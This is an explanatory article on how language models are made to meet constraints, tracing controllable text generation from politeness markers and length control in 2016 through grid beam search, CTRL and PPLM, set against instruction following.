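# Controllable text generation and instruction following: two ways of making language models obey constraints

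## What it means to control the text a model writes

Controllable text generation (CTG) is a branch of natural language processing that develops methods for making a language model's output meet a stated condition, such as a length, a required word, a topic or a tone. The field was most active from about 2016 to 2022, when language models were fairly fluent but did not reliably follow requests. Researchers added labels to the training text, used separate classifiers, or applied rules that changed how the model chose each word. Instruction following instead states the condition in the prompt as an ordinary sentence and relies on the model to follow it. Both approaches act on the same process, in which a model writes text one small piece at a time.

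### How a language model produces text

A language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. The opening text that the model receives is called the prefix. For a given prefix, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

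Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, work through an example with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts them to probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08, which make up the next-token distribution. The program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a preset maximum length. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked at each step.

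This loop does not set the length of the text in advance. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens* that the length emerges during writing, when the model generates the end-of-sequence token. The loop also does not check the finished text against a requirement, such as containing a certain word.

A decoding method is the rule for picking each token. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, so the same prefix always gives the same text. Jurafsky and Martin describe that text as generic and often repetitive. Greedy search can also miss a more probable text, because it never reconsiders a choice. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, and the most probable next token has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy search takes A and ends with a pair of tokens with probability 0.30, while the best pair starting with B has probability 0.36.

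Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts at once. At each step it extends all of them, scores every extension by the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities, and keeps only the best few. With two partial texts, it would find the better pair above. Because each further token can only lower the sum, the raw score favours short texts. Implementers correct for this by dividing the sum by the text's length raised to a power, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts between 0.6 and 1.0. Beam search suits translation and summarization, where the length of a good output is fairly predictable. Developers have largely abandoned it for conversation and creative writing, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). It still matters to the history of control because researchers can use the set of competing partial texts to enforce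 a required word.

Most current systems instead use sampling, which draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability. Each rare token is unlikely, but there are so many that pure sampling picks them often enough to produce odd sentences. One remedy is temperature, a number by which the program divides every logit before softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from .44 to .59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to .95, and a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. Two other remedies exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

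These settings control how predictable a text is. A low temperature does not make a text cheerful or forty words long unless the model was already likely to produce such a text.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of text, so it continues a request as it would any other text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, reproduce two failures from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the model produced a second request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", it wrote "The small dog crossed the road." Both outputs are reasonable continuations, because requests like the first often appear in lists of similar requests, and a sentence about a small dog may well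 go on to say what the dog did.

People could still use a base model for specific tasks by writing a prefix that made the text they wanted a likely continuation. To classify the sentence "I like Jackie Chan", for example, one can give the model the prefix 'The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is:' and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Similarly, a prefix that looks like the heading of a five-star review makes an enthusiastic continuation more likely. This method is indirect and offers no obvious way to request a specific length, such as fifty words.

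An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further on requests paired with suitable responses. At this stage the model is still trained to predict the next token. Developers commonly add another stage, in which the model learns from people's preferences between alternative responses. Jurafsky and Martin note that the requests in the training data can include length restrictions and other constraints. The resulting model treats even an unfinished sentence as a question. In an example from RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, the instruction-tuned model Tülu 3 405B receives "The president of the United States in 2006 was" and replies with a full sentence naming George W. Bush, followed by the dates of his two terms.

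Instruction tuning changes the model's probabilities but not the generation loop. The model still writes one token at a time, with no step that counts the words or checks for missing ones.

### Hard and soft constraints

A constraint is a condition that the generated text must meet. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separates explicit control, where someone states the condition in the input, from implicit control, where the condition applies without being stated. For example, a customer-service system should stay courteous whether or not the customer asks for courtesy. The history of controllable text generation and instruction following mostly concerns explicit constraints.

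A hard constraint concerns form, and a program can check it by rule. A soft constraint concerns meaning or manner, and checking it takes a trained classifier or a human reader. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) gives JSON format (a standard layout for structured data), three bullet points and exactly 100 words as examples of hard constraints, and a specified emotional tone as an example of a soft one. *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes lexical constraints (which words appear), structural constraints (how the text is organized) and semantic constraints (such as emotion and topic). Lexical and structural constraints are mostly hard, while semantic constraints are mostly soft.

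The word "hard" refers to how a constraint is checked, not how difficult it is to satisfy. A few lines of code can check whether a text has exactly 50 words, but writing such a text can be difficult for a language model, partly because tokens and words do not match one to one. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions*, argue that language models also lack any explicit mechanism for counting. A soft constraint, such as a cheerful tone, can be easy to satisfy but difficult to check, because two readers may disagree about whether the model succeeded. *VerIF* (2025) compared code and a language model as checkers and found code more accurate for hard constraints and the language model more accurate for soft ones.

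Some conditions can count as either hard or soft control, depending on how they are worded. Liang and colleagues class a ban on specific harmful terms as hard control and the removal of toxic content as soft control, although the two often serve the same purpose. A list of forbidden words makes the condition checkable by rule, but it misses every offensive sentence that avoids those words.

Controlled text has to be worth reading as well as meet its constraint. Liang and colleagues also require fluency, helpfulness and diversity of any controlled output, and illustrate the failure with "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", which stays on topic but is ungrammatical. Similarly, the word "battery" repeated fifty times would satisfy both a word limit and a keyword requirement. A method that makes a model obey constraints more often but ruins its prose has not solved the problem, and checking only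 the constraint will not reveal this failure.

### Two ways of writing the problem down

Let X be the input, Y the text that the model writes, and c the constraint. CTG keeps c as a separate variable. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, the model generates Y with probability

$$P(Y \mid X, c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_\theta(Y_i \mid Y_{<i}, X, c)$$

Here n is the number of tokens in Y, Y_i is the token at position i, Y_{<i} is the tokens before it, and θ is the model's parameters. The formula is the same product that gives the probability of any text, except that every token also depends on c. X is typically an unfinished text and Y its continuation. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, c is "positive sentiment", X is "I am always", and an acceptable result is "I am always happy to see you".

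The formula doesn't specify how c affects the probabilities, and most CTG research was about that. Liang and colleagues sort the methods by when the intervention happens. A researcher can build the condition into the model during training, or leave the trained model as it is and intervene while it writes, for instance by changing its token probabilities. Decoding-time control means changing how tokens are chosen during generation, without retraining the model.

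Instruction following has no separate c. The constraint is part of X, in words, and Chen and colleagues reduce the formula to

$$Y = \mathrm{LLM}(X)$$

where LLM is a large language model that follows instructions. Underneath, the model still multiplies token probabilities, each now conditioned on an X that happens to include the constraint. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, call the conversion from a control variable to a sentence "verbalizing" the constraint.

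The move changes which part of the system has to interpret the constraint. In CTG, c usually takes one of a few values that the researcher fixed, such as positive or negative, and a purpose-built component gives each value its effect. In instruction following, "cheerful", "upbeat" and "make it sound as if we're delighted" are three different inputs that call for much the same output, and the model itself has to work out the condition from the wording. It also has to distinguish the constraint from the task. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) defines an instruction as a task description together with a set of constraints, and counts the instruction as followed only if the output meets every constraint. Under this demanding standard, a model that met each of four constraints 90 percent of the time, independently, would meet all four in about 66 percent of its outputs.

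### One request, handled both ways

Suppose a shop wants a cheerful product note of 40 to 60 words that mentions "battery" and never mentions price. The product is a portable lamp. This text would do:

> This lamp goes with you from the desk to the garden. Charged on Friday, it lasts until Monday. The handle folds flat, and the warm light makes any supper feel like a small holiday.

The note has 50 words. A CTG researcher would give a base model a prefix such as "Meet the lamp that" and build a component for each constraint. The user of an instruction-tuned model would type two sentences: "Write a cheerful product note for our portable lamp in 40 to 60 words. Mention the battery and do not mention the price."

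| Constraint | Kind | What the CTG researcher builds | What the user types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful tone | Soft | A sentiment classifier that favours cheerful continuations | "cheerful" |
| 40 to 60 words | Hard | A rule that blocks the end-of-sequence token before word 40 and stops the text by word 60 | "in 40 to 60 words" |
| Mentions "battery" | Hard | A search that accepts only texts containing the word | "Mention the battery" |
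| Never mentions price | Hard as a word list, soft as a matter of meaning | A banned list: "price", "cost", "cheap" and so on | "do not mention the price" |

To enforce a banned list, the program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero before each choice and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. If "all" were forbidden in the four-word example, "the" would rise from .33 to .59, "your" from .15 to .26 and "that" from .08 to .15. A forbidden token then cannot appear, however high its original probability. A word that the vocabulary splits into several tokens is harder to ban, because the program has to block the whole sequence while still allowing other words that begin with the same token.

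The guarantee covers only the words on the list. Adding "charge" would rule out the note's last sentence, even though it is about electricity, while "it won't empty your wallet" would pass because it contains no obvious price word. The length rule is similarly limited, since it can force a stop at word 60 in the middle of a sentence. The sentiment component guarantees even less. It relies on an attribute classifier, a model that estimates how likely a text is to have a given property, and can only make cheerful continuations more probable.

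The typed request needs none of these parts. An instruction-tuned model may well apply "do not mention the price" to the wallet but not to the charging, as the shop intended. But no component enforces any of the four conditions, so nothing prevents the model from writing 64 words.

The same checkers can judge text produced by either method. A checker is any program, classifier or judging model that tests whether a text meets a constraint. For keywords, Chen and colleagues convert every word to its lower-case dictionary form before looking for a match, so "Batteries" would count as "battery". For length, they test whether the word count falls within an interval, and for sentiment, they use a trained classifier. Most comparisons of control methods report their results as a satisfaction rate, which is the share of outputs that a checker accepts.

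The shop's request is the same in both columns of the table, but researchers now describe fulfilling it quite differently. Why did getting a model to obey a stated constraint once need its own research field? What does a test measure when the constraint is a sentence the model must first interpret? And why do Chen and colleagues, whose benchmark covers ordinary matters like sentiment, keywords and word counts, call responding to explicit constraints a significant aspect of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend?

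## 2016 to 2018: fixing words, length and style in task-specific models

The first neural models that researchers tried to control each did a single job. A translation model turned English sentences into German ones, and a summarization model turned the opening sentence of a news story into a headline. Most were encoder-decoder networks, in which an encoder converts the input into vectors (lists of numbers) and a decoder writes the output token by token. Developers trained them only on pairs of inputs and outputs, so the models had no way to follow a request. If a user had typed "Please be polite" in front of an English sentence, the model would most likely have translated those words into German too.

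Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, recall that older statistical systems, which assembled translations from stored phrases, made it fairly easy to add a specialist dictionary or force the translation of a certain word. The move to neural networks removed most of these options. Researchers restored some of them by giving the model an extra input and training it to follow that input, and others by changing the procedure that searches for the output.

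### A politeness marker in translation

German speakers address a friend as "du" and a stranger as "Sie", while English has only "you". A translation model therefore has to choose a form of address, often without guidance from the English sentence. In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) let the user choose by adding a token for either familiar or polite address to the end of the English sentence. They called this kind of added information a side constraint.

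The model learned what the markers meant from examples. Sennrich and colleagues used 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles and wrote rules to detect German pronouns and imperative verbs. The rules labelled 0.48 million pairs as polite and 1.09 million as informal. During training, they gave each labelled sentence its correct marker only half the time, so that the model would still work without one. They also gave half of the neutral sentences a random marker, which taught the model to ignore the marker when a sentence addressed nobody.

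On 2,000 test sentences containing "you" or a related form, the model used polite address in 351 translations when it received no marker and in 1,728 when it received the polite one. The rest of the translations with the polite marker were neutral (208) or informal (64). Sennrich and colleagues also measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Setting each marker to match the human translation raised BLEU from 20.7 to 23.9.

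The form of address is a hard constraint, but the marker only made the requested form more likely. "You foolish boy" became "Du dummer Junge", with the familiar pronoun, even when the marker was set to polite, because the English wording so strongly suggested familiarity.

The translation company SYSTRAN built a similar marker into its commercial engine. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) reports 70 to 80 percent accuracy on politeness in a preliminary English-to-Korean test. The meaning stayed exactly the same across politeness settings in 43 of 50 sentences.

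Other properties were harder to label. No list of pronouns separates formal from informal English, so *Multi-Task Neural Models for Translating Between Styles Within and Across Languages* (2018) describes a way of estimating formality with two language models, one for each style. For every English sentence s in a French-English corpus, the researchers computed

$$CED(s) = H_{formal}(s) - H_{informal}(s)$$

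where H is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the sentence. A low value means that the sentence resembles formal English more than informal English. The researchers selected the sentences that best matched each style and attached markers to them. Researchers later used similar labels, known as control codes, to steer large general-purpose language models.

### Length as an extra input

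A summarization model learns the usual length of a headline from its training data, but a user may need a shorter one for a small screen. Earlier systems enforced a limit crudely, by blocking the end-of-sequence token, generating a fixed number of words and cutting off the excess. *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders* (Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues, 2016) compared two decoding-time methods with two that changed the model itself. It measured length in bytes, which for plain English text means characters.

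One decoding-time method blocked the end token until the text reached the desired length. The other allowed the end token at any point but discarded candidates whose length fell outside a permitted range.

In the first of the trained methods, the decoder receives the remaining length as an extra input at every step. If l is the remaining length and y_t the word just written, then

$$l_1 = \text{desired length}, \qquad l_{t+1} = \max(0,\; l_t - \text{bytes}(y_t))$$

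If a decoder has 30 bytes left and writes a six-byte word, it receives the value 24 at the next step. The other trained method supplies the length only once, before the first word. It multiplies the desired length by a learned vector and places the result in the decoder's memory, and the network then has to keep track of the remaining length itself.

For one story with a 30-byte target, this second model's nine candidate headlines ran from 28 to 32 bytes, and four had exactly 30. The standard model's candidates for the same story ran from 32 to 57 bytes. The second model wrote "two cases of bird flu in turkey", while the standard model wrote "two people tested positive for bird flu in eastern turkey".

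The trained methods also tended to produce better summaries at longer lengths. With every method limited to 75 bytes, the remaining-length model scored 23.88 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human summaries, against 23.07 and 22.77 for the decoding-time methods. At 30 bytes, Kikuchi and colleagues found no significant difference between trained and decoding-time control. They suggest that the training data contained too few examples of such severe shortening. A 30-byte summary was about 15 percent as long as its source, while the training headlines averaged 30 percent. Too few examples would hold back the trained methods in particular, because they must learn from similar cases how to fit a sentence to a length, while a decoding-time rule only counts bytes.

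### Several properties at once

*Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation* (Ficler and Goldberg, 2017) controlled six properties at once, rather than a single one such as politeness or length. Its model wrote sentences for film reviews, and the six properties were theme, sentiment, length, use of adjectives, personal voice and professional style. The model represented each chosen value as a vector of 20 numbers, joined the six vectors and fed the result to the network at every step along with the previous word.

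The settings could be combined in 480 ways, so training a separate model for each combination was impractical. Separate models did better when Ficler and Goldberg fixed only one or two common properties, but each additional property left fewer matching sentences to train on. A single model could learn from all 2.77 million training sentences.

To test this sharing, they removed every sentence that was both about plot and in a personal voice from the training data, then had the retrained model generate that combination. All its sentences used a personal pronoun, and 82.4 percent were about plot, compared with 97.8 percent for a model that had seen the combination. The model could combine properties it had learned separately, though less reliably.

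The success rates depended heavily on how each property was checked. A sentence counted as personal if it contained "I" or "my", and the model met this condition every time. Word lists decided the theme, so "scripture" counted as evidence that a sentence was about plot. Human judges could tell which of two sentences was meant to sound professional 72.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and could tell positive from negative sentences 86.3 percent of the time. Some of the sentiment errors probably came from the training labels, because Ficler and Goldberg gave every sentence the score of the whole review.

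Their model needed all six labels on every training sentence. *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) avoided this requirement with a variational autoencoder, a network with an encoder that compresses a sentence into a vector z and a generator that rebuilds the sentence from z. Training also keeps the vectors close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that the generator can turn a random draw from it into a plausible sentence. Hu and colleagues added a separate code c for the properties they wanted to control, such as sentiment and tense.

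A discriminator, which is an attribute classifier that takes part in training, checked whether each generated sentence had the property given in c. The generator minimized

$$L_G = L_{VAE} + \lambda_c L_{attr,c} + \lambda_z L_{attr,z}$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and vectors that deviate from the standard distribution. The second penalizes sentences in which the discriminator does not detect the requested property. The third penalizes sentences from which the encoder cannot recover z, which discourages the generator from altering the rest of the sentence when c changes. The weights λ_c and λ_z were both 0.1.

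Choosing a word is a discrete step, so gradients from the discriminator can't pass back through it to improve the generator. Hu and colleagues instead gave the discriminator an average of all possible words, weighted by their probabilities, and lowered the temperature during training until the average was close to a single word.

Changing the sentiment code while holding z fixed turned "the film is strictly routine!" into "the film is full of imagination." A separate classifier found the requested sentiment in 85.1 percent of the generated sentences, compared with 82.2 percent for an earlier autoencoder without discriminators. That classifier was only 90 percent accurate on a standard test set, so some of the apparent failures may have been classification errors. Others were clearly generation errors, such as "he is a horrible actor 's most part".

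Each discriminator could learn from its own data, and a list of labelled words and phrases was enough to train the one for tense. But Hu and colleagues worked only with sentences of up to 15 words. Ficler and Goldberg criticized the method as hard to scale, and *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) also contrasts Hu and colleagues' short sentences with Ficler and Goldberg's wider range of properties.

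All these methods needed a separate mechanism for each constraint because the models could not follow written instructions. Controlling a new property required new labels and another round of training. This was the first reason control became a separate research field. The trained methods also produced some outputs that violated the constraint, a particular problem for translators.

### Grid beam search

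*Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (Hokamp and Liu, 2017) presents a search method that guarantees that required words appear in the output. A translator can use it to keep a corrected phrase in the next draft, and a software company can use it to keep its product terms in every manual. The method changes only the search, so it works with an existing model that writes token by token.

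Suppose the note about the portable lamp must contain "battery", "garden" and "handle", and each word is one token. Ordinary beam search may discard every partial text, or hypothesis, that contains "battery". Grid beam search avoids this by keeping a separate beam for each number of required tokens already covered. The beams form a grid indexed by the time step t and the number of covered tokens c, and the beam at (t, c) holds up to k hypotheses.

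A hypothesis is closed if it has begun a required phrase but not finished it, and open otherwise. If the phrase "battery life" were required, a hypothesis that had started it with "battery" would be closed until it added "life". The algorithm fills the beam at (t, c) with candidates from the previous step in three ways:

- **Generate:** an open hypothesis in row c adds a token that the model considers probable and stays in row c.
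- **Start:** an open hypothesis in row c − 1 adds the first token of a constraint it has not yet covered and moves up to row c.
- **Continue:** a closed hypothesis in row c − 1 adds the next token of its unfinished phrase and moves up to row c.

The algorithm then ranks the candidates by the model's probability and keeps the best k. In the lamp example, "The" might be in row 0 after one step. Adding "battery" moves it to row 1, where the algorithm ranks it against other two-word openings that contain one of the keywords. After eleven steps, "The battery lasts all weekend in the garden and the handle" could be in row 3, and the sentence could then end with "folds flat".

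The returned text must contain all three words because the search accepts finished hypotheses only from the top row. A hypothesis moves up a row only by adding a required token, and a record of covered constraints ensures that no constraint is counted twice. The model's probabilities affect where the words appear but cannot keep them out of the text. If no hypothesis in the top row ends before the maximum length, the search returns no text.

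Counting the covered words takes much less work than tracking which ones they are. Three keywords give 2³ = 8 possible subsets but only four counts:

| Keywords covered | Subsets that share the row |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Battery; garden; handle |
| 2 | Battery and garden; battery and handle; garden and handle |
| 3 | All three |

A method that Anderson and colleagues published in 2017 for image captions keeps a separate beam for each subset of the keywords. *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (Papay and Klinger, 2026) describes this method using a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves from one state to another as it reads each token. The automaton for the lamp note has eight states, one for each subset of keywords covered so far. Ten keywords would need 1,024 states, while grid beam search would need 11 rows.

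Hokamp and Liu tested grid beam search by simulating a translator who supplied up to three missing words at a time from a human translation. Over three rounds, the BLEU score for English to German rose from 18.44 to 43.92. Some increase was inevitable, since the forced words came from the text used for scoring. In a second experiment, they extracted a list of technical terms from software translations and required the matching terms in new sentences. They also tried inserting the terms at random places, to separate the benefit of good placement from that of merely including the words. For English to German, BLEU rose from 26.17 to 27.99 with grid beam search but fell to 25.18 with random insertion. For English to Portuguese, random insertion raised the score from 15.41 to 18.26, while grid beam search raised it to 29.15.

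### Dynamic beam allocation

Grid beam search still slows down as the number of required tokens grows, because each token adds a row of k hypotheses. The size of the search also changes from sentence to sentence, which makes it hard to run efficiently on graphics processors. Post and Vilar solved both problems by keeping one beam of fixed size and dividing it among the rows, which they call banks.

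At each step, their algorithm collects the k best continuations overall, the best continuation of each hypothesis, and every hypothesis extended by each required token it still lacks. It sorts these candidates into banks by the number of required tokens they contain and gives each bank a share of the k places in the beam. With five places and four required tokens, for example, each of the five banks (zero to four tokens) gets one place. Early in the sentence, no candidate contains two required tokens yet, so the algorithm gives the unused places to the lower banks. It blocks the end-of-sequence token for each hypothesis until that hypothesis contains every required token.

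For one-token keywords and a beam size of 10, the number of hypotheses that each method may keep at one step is:

| Method | 3 keywords | 10 keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton-constrained beam search | 80 | 10,240 |
| Grid beam search | 40 | 110 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | 10 | 10 |

In Post and Vilar's tests, dynamic beam allocation took about 0.6 seconds per sentence regardless of the number of constraints, about three times as long as unconstrained translation. Adding constraints also leaves fewer places for each bank in a fixed beam, which can lower quality. With a beam of five and four required words chosen at random from the human translation, the output contained every required word but had a lower BLEU score than the unconstrained system's.

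### Easy words first

In September 2026, Papay and Klinger showed that grid beam search also influences the order of the required words. Hypotheses that have covered different required words compete in the same row. If "garden" is a common word and "handle" a rare one, a hypothesis that contains "garden" is usually more probable. The search therefore tends to keep it and leave "handle" for later, even when using "handle" first would lead to a more probable sentence.

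Their repair, fair grid beam search, takes account of the words still to come. It ranks each hypothesis h by

$$\ln P(h) - C(h)$$

where C(h) estimates the cost of covering the remaining constraints. The cost of a token is the negative logarithm of its average probability, so rare words cost more. Suppose "garden" has an average probability of 1 in 100 and "handle" 1 in 1,000, which gives costs of about 4.6 and 6.9. A hypothesis with "garden" has a log probability of −10, and one with "handle" has −11.5. The ordinary method prefers the first. After subtracting the cost of the word that each still lacks, the scores are −16.9 and −16.1, and the second moves ahead. Both also lack "battery", which lowers the two scores equally.

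Papay and Klinger had a small language model write 1,000 one-sentence stories, each of which had to include five random words. Under grid beam search, the correlation between a word's frequency and its position among the five was −0.10, so common words tended to come slightly earlier. Neither the automaton method nor fair grid beam search showed a significant correlation. In a second test with a larger model and related words, the correlation was −0.28 for grid beam search and −0.06 for the fair version.

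The repair also found more probable sentences, but the improvement in the first test was small. The average negative log probability, where lower is better, fell from 60.81 to 60.48, while the automaton method reached 58.40 in roughly twice the time. The fair method has to do a calculation for every subset of constraints, but this does not require running the language model and took less than 3 percent of the method's total time. Both tests kept the required words out of the prompt. When Papay and Klinger included them in preliminary trials, the words' average probabilities changed and the fair method became erratic.

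### What a guaranteed word leaves out

The guarantee is only that a required word will appear, not that it will fit the sentence. Post and Vilar took a German sentence that means "One is said to have been a high-ranking member from Berlin" and forced different words into its English translation. Requiring "is said to" corrected the model's original mistranslation, "should have been". Requiring "weak" produced "One weak point was to have been a high-ranking member from Berlin", which makes little sense.

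Requiring "Hamburg" gave a fluent sentence with the wrong city, yet the model scored it above a more accurate version that used "powerful" in place of "high-ranking". Probability was an unreliable guide to quality in the other direction too. When Post and Vilar forced in words from human translations, the model's scores fell while BLEU generally rose.

The search usually placed suitable words well. Post and Vilar found a correlation of 0.82 between the positions of required phrases in the output and in the human translation. But someone had to supply them. When Post and Vilar chose the constraints automatically, from a table of likely phrase translations or a dictionary of names extracted from film subtitles, the translations did not improve. They found the dictionary too noisy, and the search enforced its wrong entries as strictly as its correct ones.

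## 2019 to 2022: steering general language models with codes and classifiers

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 GB of English web text. It could continue almost any opening in fluent English, whereas earlier translation and summarization models were each built for one task. But users could direct it only by choosing the opening words. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) shows a sample that begins with the prefix "The potato" and moves on to cauliflower, bread and garlic mash. A user who wanted a complaint about potatoes, or a science article about them, had to keep sampling until the model produced one.

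Researchers tried two remedies. One was to train a new general model that took a label with every text. The other was to keep GPT-2 unchanged and steer it as it generated text, usually with a small attribute classifier.

### CTRL and its codes

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text and placed a control code in front of every training sequence. The code worked like the politeness marker in translation, but nobody had to detect pronouns or label sentences, because it came from the source of each document. Wikipedia articles got the code "Wikipedia", Amazon customer reviews got "Reviews", and posts from individual Reddit forums got codes such as "Legal" and "Relationships". The model then learned to predict the next token as usual, with the code c always in view. Training minimized

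$$L = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

where x_i is the token at position i and x_{<i} is the tokens before it.

The same prefix led to different texts under different codes. After "My neighbor is", the code "Relationships" produced "a jerk and I don't know what to do", while "Legal" produced text about a dispute over a swimming pool. A second code could narrow the first, for example by setting the star rating of a review. Keskar and colleagues also kept the web address at the start of many training documents, so a user could make up an address containing a date and a subject, and the model would write a matching article.

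CTRL's codes had to be chosen before training, which took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialized TPU chips. The model had more than 50 codes, but a user who wanted something else, such as formal English, needed another round of training. A code also names a kind of text to imitate, so it is less useful for specifying what to leave out, as *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) points out.

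Each code also carried over the other typical features of its source. Krause and colleagues had CTRL continue the openings of book chapters in a positive or negative tone. On a five-point scale of positivity, human raters gave the positive continuations 2.86 and the negative ones 2.90, so the setting had no useful effect. The raters found that about 30 percent of the continuations resembled Amazon reviews, which CTRL had learned sentiment from.

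### Dividing the work with Bayes' rule

Let x be a text and a an attribute, such as positive sentiment. CTRL learns p(x|a), the probability of the text given the attribute. GPT-2 has learned only p(x), the probability of the text. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(x \mid a) = \frac{p(x)\, p(a \mid x)}{p(a)}$$

The denominator p(a) is the overall probability of the attribute. It is the same for every text, so it cannot make one text more probable than another, and dropping it leaves

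$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x)$$

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The factor p(x) is an existing language model, and p(a|x) is an attribute classifier. A developer can therefore train the expensive language model once and add a cheap classifier for each new attribute. Dathathri and colleagues used a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and classifiers with about 1,000 parameters per attribute.

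The simplest way to apply the formula is to generate complete texts and keep each one with a probability equal to its classifier score. Yang and Klein (2021) note in *FUDGE* that this procedure, called rejection sampling, can be very inefficient. In Dathathri and colleagues' tests, only 11.1 percent of GPT-2's unsteered texts were on the requested topic. At that rate, even with a perfect classifier, a user would need about nine attempts for each acceptable text, and about 81 if a second, independent condition were equally rare. Researchers therefore looked for ways to apply the classifier while the model generates the text.

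### PPLM: changing the model's memory of the text

Dathathri and colleagues' method, the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), relies on the way transformers such as GPT-2 store information about earlier text. In each layer, a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token. To predict the next token, it compares the current position with the stored keys and combines the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. Let H_t be all the keys and values stored by step t. The earlier text affects later predictions only through H_t, so changing H_t changes what the model writes next without altering the existing text.

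PPLM goes through three steps for each new token:

1. In a forward pass, the program runs GPT-2 on the text so far, and the attribute classifier computes log p(a|x).
2. In a backward pass, the program computes the gradient of that value with respect to the stored keys and values, which is the direction of change that raises it fastest. It then moves a correction, ΔH_t, in that direction. It usually repeats this update three to ten times.
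3. The program runs GPT-2 again with the corrected keys and values, obtains new next-token probabilities and draws a token from them.

The update in the second step is

$$\Delta H_t^{\text{new}} = \Delta H_t + \alpha\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

where g is the gradient, α is the step size and the denominator, with its exponent γ, limits the influence of the gradient's length. The correction starts at zero, and GPT-2's own parameters never change.

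Following the classifier alone soon ruins the prose, because a text can score highly on an attribute while making little sense. The update therefore also lowers the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the corrected next-token probabilities have moved from GPT-2's original ones. Dathathri and colleagues gave this term a weight of 0.01. As a second safeguard, they drew each token from a blend of the two distributions, proportional to

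$$\tilde{p}^{\,\gamma_{gm}}\, p^{\,1-\gamma_{gm}}$$

where p̃ is the corrected distribution, p is the original one, and the exponent γ_gm is between 0.8 and 0.95.

The classifier could be very simple. For topics, Dathathri and colleagues used a list of typical words and added up the probabilities GPT-2 gave each of them as the next token. Raising this sum also made related words more likely. In one text steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" came before "laws", the first listed word to appear. For sentiment, they trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews.

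The classifier could also rank finished texts. The full method generated several texts with the corrected memory, discarded repetitive ones and kept the one with the highest attribute score. Dathathri and colleagues tested the gradient step and the ranking separately, with these results from human judges:

| Version | On the requested topic | With the requested sentiment | Fluency, topic test (1 to 5) | Fluency, sentiment test (1 to 5) |
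|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 11.1% | 19.3% | 3.60 | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 41.5% | 3.68 | 3.65 |
| Gradient only | 46.9% | 39.6% | 3.39 | 2.79 |
| Gradient and ranking | 51.7% | 73.7% | 3.52 | 3.29 |
| CTRL | 50.0% | 76.7% | 3.63 | 3.54 |

Most of the improvement in topic control came from the gradient. Ranking can only choose among the texts GPT-2 writes, and few of those were about space or religion. Positive and negative texts are much more common, so for sentiment, ranking alone did about as well as the gradient alone. PPLM roughly matched CTRL without training the language model. The CTRL figures come from separate paired comparisons, in which the full PPLM scored 56.0 percent for topic and 70.0 percent for sentiment.

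PPLM can also steer away from an attribute by following the gradient in the opposite direction. Dathathri and colleagues tested this on toxic language, using adversarial triggers, strings of text that other researchers had optimized to make GPT-2 write racist output. PPLM reduced the share of toxic texts from 63.6 to 4.6 percent. The results were less consistent for three ordinary prefixes that each named an ethnic or religious group. Toxicity fell from 10 to 6 percent for one and from 12 to 4 percent for another, but rose from 8 to 10 percent for the third.

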